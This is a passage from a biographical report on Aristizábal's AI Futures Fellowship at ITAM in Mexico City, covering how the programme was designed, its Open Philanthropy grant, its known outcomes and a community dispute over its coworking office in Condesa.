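Aristizábal was at ITAM by March 2023, when RCG listed her as an adviser. On 28 July 2023, she announced a research programme there, the AI Futures Fellowship, with Jaime Andrés Fernández, who had led the Colombian EA community. The plan was to bring students and young researchers to Mexico City for eight weeks in January and February 2024 to study catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI.

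She and Fernández, both Colombians, were the programme's two main staff members, and she later wrote that they were proud of "having kickstarted" it. No source found so far gives her a formal title at ITAM. According to the undated ITAM staff page *Christoph Winter*, Winter was the programme's faculty adviser. He is a law professor at the university who works on AI governance and founded the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation.

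### How the fellowship was meant to work

Each fellow would agree on a project with a mentor at the start and work on it for the eight weeks. According to *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023), most fellows would write a research report on a specific problem, but a fellow could instead study an area and summarise it. The announcement's examples were interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), global race dynamics (how competition to build AI affects safety) and compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it runs on). Fellows could also work with each other or with visiting experts, and would have weekly meetings, seminars and question sessions with specialists.

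Applicants could come from any country. The organisers expected most to be between the end of an undergraduate degree and a postdoctoral post, but they would consider other exceptional people. Applicants needed research skills but no machine learning experience. This opened the programme to lawyers, economists and political scientists, whose training suits questions about race dynamics or regulation better than interpretability. The organisers accepted summaries, perhaps because eight weeks is a short time for a newcomer to learn a field and write something original about it.

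Mentors would help define the project, read drafts, hold regular calls, introduce the fellow to useful people and give career advice. The organisers asked for about an hour a week and paid $1,000, or roughly $125 an hour at that pace. They suggested that mentors could use the programme to make progress on a project they had never found time for. Staff would meet fellows regularly about time management, wellbeing and motivation so that mentors could concentrate on the research. The organisers encouraged mentors to come to Mexico but let them work remotely, which allowed the programme to use specialists who would not spend two months there.

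The organisers also wanted other AI researchers to work alongside the fellows. They offered spare desks to people working on technical AI safety or AI governance, for up to two months, with lunch on weekdays. They gave priority to visitors who would have the most useful exchanges with the fellows or gain the most from being there. By default, visitors paid for their own travel and accommodation, but the organisers invited anyone who could not afford this to let them know.

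No source found so far shows whether fellows received a stipend, travel money or housing. If the two months in another country were unpaid, they would have excluded many of the people for whom Aristizábal had co-written her career guide seven months earlier.

### The grant

Open Philanthropy recommended a $390,155 grant for the programme, made to Aristizábal by name with ITAM as host. Good Ventures, the foundation that has paid for much of Open Philanthropy's grant-making, lists the award under August 2023 in its *Grants Database*. That is later than the announcement, so she and Fernández either knew the money was coming or invited applications before they were sure of it.

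Aristizábal's grant was large for an eight-week programme. The next few grants that Good Ventures lists under global catastrophic risks, all from September 2023, include $151,678 for office space for an AI safety group in the Boston area and $60,000 for courses on existential risk at MIT. Even 17 mentors would have cost only $17,000, less than 5 per cent of her grant. The rest presumably went on staff, the office, food and perhaps support for fellows, but no budget found so far shows how she divided the money or whether it was also meant to cover later editions.

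Open Philanthropy classified the grant under "growing and empowering the community" of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures also listed it under global catastrophic risks, rather than under its separate heading for risks from advanced AI. Both treated the fellowship mainly as a way to bring new people into the field, so the main test of its success is what the fellows did afterwards. Open Philanthropy announced on 18 November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

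### What came of it

The fellowship did take place. Aristizábal and Fernández wrote on 14 February 2024 that they were running it. The sources found so far don't include the number of fellows, their names, their projects or any of their reports. No evaluation by the organisers, ITAM or the funder appears to be public.

The fellows' office had space for about 17 people to work and about 35 to attend a talk, which roughly limits how many fellows there could have been. If every desk had gone to a fellow and the whole grant had paid for this one edition, the cost would have been about $23,000 per fellow. With fewer fellows it would have been higher, although the grant also paid for whatever visitors gained from the programme.

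Aristizábal reported "overwhelmingly positive feedback" from fellows and visitors, several of them Latin American. She was defending her choice of office at the time, so the comment is not much evidence about the research or the mentoring. She also wrote that many of them did not belong to the effective altruism (EA) community. If so, the programme reached people the movement's usual channels might have missed, as a funder trying to enlarge the field would want. The organisers had advertised on the movement's own forum, and an effective altruism job board listed the programme within three days, so they must also have recruited elsewhere.

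She and Fernández hoped to run the fellowship again, but no source found so far shows that they did. The only hint is an undated note they added to their February post, where they wrote that their plans were "changing quickly". The note was about the office and could mean that they had found another building, postponed the next edition of the fellowship or given up on it.

### The argument over the office

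The February post, *Coworking space in Mexico City*, led to the only substantial public criticism of the programme found so far. In it, AmAristizabal and Fernandez (2024) asked whether other teams or individuals wanted to share the fellowship's office at Haab Project, a coworking business in Condesa, an expensive and fashionable district. The organisers wanted to keep the room for future fellowships and let other tenants use it when the fellows were away. They described the idea as exploratory.

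Sandra Malagón, who had led much of the Spanish-speaking movement's growth, objected a week later. She wrote that she and other local members had already raised concerns about the cost of Haab and how it looked to Mexicans. She said that local people had problems with inclusion there and in Condesa generally, and that the city had other excellent places where they would feel welcome. She worried that Mexico's main workspace for people aligned with effective altruism would not be what those already working there wanted, though she allowed that she might be biased. Another commenter described a backlash in Condesa against remote workers, whose arrival had changed the area so much that restaurants were using less chilli and printing menus in English.

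Aristizábal replied on 22 February that the office belonged to a university programme "focused exclusively on AI", which was not an EA space or meant for EA community building in Mexico. She said she would be glad to see others do that work. She pointed out that most of the ITAM colleagues who had worked closely with them were Mexican. She also argued that Haab was in practice cheaper than many alternatives because its staff handled catering, furniture and events, which she would otherwise have had to hire someone to do.

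She also argued that the arrangement had allowed the programme to accept visitors from low- and middle-income countries and to subsidise places for people who could not otherwise have come. She agreed that Condesa was gentrified, but thought this had some benefits for a global programme, since visitors who spoke no Spanish could get around easily. She knew of no discrimination at the office, asked anyone who did to report it, and noted that Malagón had never been there.

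Malagón answered that she had never questioned using the office for the fellowship. She objected to opening it to others through a post on the EA Forum, which she thought would make it the movement's main workspace in Mexico whatever the organisers intended. She added that local people had proposed their own coworking space, and that Aristizábal, who had reviewed the proposal, had thought it a bad idea the year before.

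Michelle Bruno Hz, a Mexican member of the community, made the same complaint in more detail on 25 February. According to Bruno, Aristizábal had called the earlier, identical proposal unviable, and it was later turned down. Bruno asked what had changed and requested a published comparison of Haab with cheaper offices. She had visited Haab while looking at sites for the earlier project, and she cited public reviews that described classism and discrimination against Mexicans. She also wrote that some people who had attended the fellowship called Haab the "EA Hub" of Mexico, but that students she asked at the university had never heard of it. Alonso Flores, who had not visited, thought keeping the room made sense for the fellowship, but that the organisers should have asked what the Mexican community needed before looking for tenants.

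Aristizábal's reply is more convincing about the fellowship than about the coworking plan. A university programme may reasonably choose an office that saves staff time, and an international programme does not have to serve the local EA community. Malagón had once defended a fellowship in Mexico City on similar grounds, writing that it was never solely for the Mexican community and was meant to connect Latin Americans with people elsewhere. But Aristizábal and Fernández also used the movement's main forum to offer desks to outside organisations. That plan went beyond a university programme, so local organisers had good reason to expect a say in it.

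There is little evidence on the other points. Neither Aristizábal nor her critics published figures on her claim about cost. The reports of discrimination are second-hand, but the lack of complaints to her is also weak evidence, because Mexicans who disliked Haab would probably have stayed away. Forum readers gave her reply 33 points, against 12 for the most popular criticism. These scores mostly reflect opinion among English-speaking readers, and Bruno had complained that a post only in English would favour an international audience.

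The critics' account of the earlier proposal matters most for judging Aristizábal's own conduct, and she does not appear to have answered it in public. She may have had good reasons for treating the two plans differently, since her office already had a programme and a grant, while a new hub would have needed tenants and money. The critics did not publish the earlier proposal in the discussion, so readers cannot tell how similar the two plans were.

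### Her present position

Aristizábal's current job is not publicly confirmed. No staff page or profile from 2025 or 2026 found so far lists one, at ITAM or elsewhere. Her forum profile, under the name AmAristizabal, gives no employer or biography. Her latest comment there, a reply to Malagón on 22 February 2024, is the most recent dated evidence of her work found so far, and shows that she was then running the fellowship with Fernández.

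Older pages place her at FHI or among RCG's advisers, but they do not show what she does now. Winter's staff page still mentions the AI Futures Fellowship, but it gives no date, so the programme may have ended, and the page does not mention Aristizábal. She may still work at ITAM or on AI risk elsewhere, since many people in such jobs have no public profile.
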